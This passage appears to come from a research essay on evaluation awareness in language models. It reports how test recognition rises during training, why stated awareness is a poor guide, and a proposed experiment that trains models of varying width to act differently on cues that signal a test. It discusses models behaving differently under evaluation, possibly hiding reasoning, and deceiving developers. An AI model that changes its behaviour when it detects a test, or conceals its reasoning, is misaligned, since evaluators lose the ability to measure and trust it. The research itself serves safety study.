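The model's situational awareness had no simple relationship to how well it behaved. In a test where the model fills in a survey and then reports its answers to a safety board, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. In another test, the model's reasoning about evaluation increased during training in the version where it learned that a high score would block its deployment, but not in the version where a low score would. The model therefore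 seems to bring up evaluation mostly when the answer matters to the outcome.

Other developers' models show similar increases. Hobbhahn reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 spontaneously mentioned being in a test about 1 or 2% of the time, and that later Claude models did so more often. He attributes the increase in Sonnet 4.5 mainly to alignment training, whereas the increase in o3 had a different source. In one small training run, Apollo and OpenAI removed every example that mentioned evaluation, and awareness still rose. By 2026 this was affecting safety assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an Anthropic report in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often.

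A model's statements about being tested are an uncertain guide to whether it recognizes tests. Suppose a model recognized a quarter of its tests throughout training, but went from saying so in 8% of those cases to saying so in 82%. The reported figure would rise from 2% to 20.5% even though recognition hadn't changed. Heidari and colleagues compared probe scores with written statements, prompt by prompt, in six open models, and the correlation never exceeded 0.19. For four of the six, the probe did no better than a random direction.

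The same uncertainty applies when the figure falls. In the log test, reasoning about oversight and rewards dropped from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of the RL run and the released version of o3, and misaligned actions dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model came to behave well for the intended reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning.

### The forecast about pretrained models

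According to a 2023 forecast, pretrained models were very unlikely to become situationally aware. Its first argument was that most internet text contains no clue to a model's situation, so knowing that it is a model in training would not help it predict the next word. Its second was that awareness would help a model deceive its developers only if the model already had long-term goals, and that such goals would help only if it was already aware. Training that improves a model one small step at a time would therefore not favor developing either.

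Berglund and colleagues took the opposite possibility seriously in the same year. They thought that GPT-3 had at best weak situational awareness, but that larger models would form increasingly detailed pictures of the world, including the companies that build language models and the machines that run them. A model might eventually work out where it fits in that world.

Measurements since then count partly against the forecast. Heidari and colleagues examined Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights at several stages of training. A probe could already separate test questions from real users' messages in the base models. Fine-tuning strengthened the distinction and changed its direction only moderately (cosine similarity before and after was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger). Written signs of evaluation awareness, most of them weak or ambiguous, increased from under 1% of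 answers in the base models to 3–4% after the first stage of fine-tuning. Evans also recalls that the base version of GPT-4 surprised his team more than Claude 3 Opus did, with its long answers about its own situation.

Still, someone reading a book of old exam papers can recognize exam questions without believing they are sitting an exam. A base model could likewise recognize benchmark questions as a type of text, which would help it predict what comes next. The forecast was about a more demanding ability, which is understanding that it is in training and that its behavior affects how its weights will change. None of the base-model results described here test for that. So the forecast was too confident about recognizing test-like situations, and whether it was right about self-knowledge remains open. It also has little bearing on today's released models, which acquire much of their measured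 awareness after pretraining.

### An experiment that varies only width

To find out what width contributes, researchers could train one transformer design at widths from 256 to 4,096 and a fixed depth. They would use μP, train every model on the same data in the same order for the same number of steps, and repeat each width with several random seeds. Huang and colleagues came close to this with their OLMo runs, but they used the same learning rate at every size and did not measure situational awareness.

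The training text would include invented documents about a fictional series of models. Some would explain how to recognize the models' tests, for instance by the name of a made-up company in the prompt. Each fact should appear in many wordings, since GPT-3 could not use facts it had seen in only one wording. The documents should also vary in how often they appear, because narrow networks tend to leave out rare topics.

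In a second stage, every model would learn that it belongs to this series, and the researchers would reward it for doing X in prompts that carry one of the signs of a test. They would then measure three things:

- **Knowledge:** the probability that the model gives to correct statements about its series.
- **Recognition:** how well a probe separates prompts with a sign of a test from matching prompts without one.
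- **Use:** how much more likely the model is to do X when a sign is present.

A difference in use could come from a habit of reacting to the sign from the second stage. The researchers should therefore test with a sign that the documents describe but that never appeared in that stage. If the model does X in response to this new sign but not to an equally unfamiliar company name, it must be using what it learned from the documents. A control group of models would train without the documents about tests, like the control model in the Pangolin experiment.

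Probes need their own controls because they tend to work better on larger models, whatever they are meant to detect. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that probe error (1 minus the AUROC) fell along a power law across five model families with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, on tasks that included judging whether statements are true. A second probe should therefore test for an equally common distinction unrelated to the model itself. Better results from the awareness probe would count as a gain in awareness only if they exceeded the improvement in this control.

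Wide networks also make it easier to fit a probe to noise. With 399 or more dimensions, a linear probe can perfectly separate 400 prompts under any labels, unless their activations are arranged in a special way. At width 512 or above, a perfect score on the prompts used to fit the probe would therefore not be evidence that it had found a real pattern. The researchers must score the probe on new prompts, and preferably reduce every network's activations to the same number of dimensions before fitting it.

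If knowledge, recognition and use developed in nearly the same way at every width, the convergence argument would hold for this ability over this range. If the narrow networks lagged but caught up in longer runs on fresh data, the cause would be training time. If they never caught up, and averaging several of them did not help, the ability would have a critical width. Networks of every width might also recognize tests equally well, while only the wide ones learn to do X exactly when they recognize one. Probes alone would not detect that difference in behavior.

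Since the sharpest measured rise came during RL, the experiment should also include an RL stage at every width. That stage would be harder to control because the model learns from its own answers, so even two networks that start with identical prompts and rewards soon train on different data.
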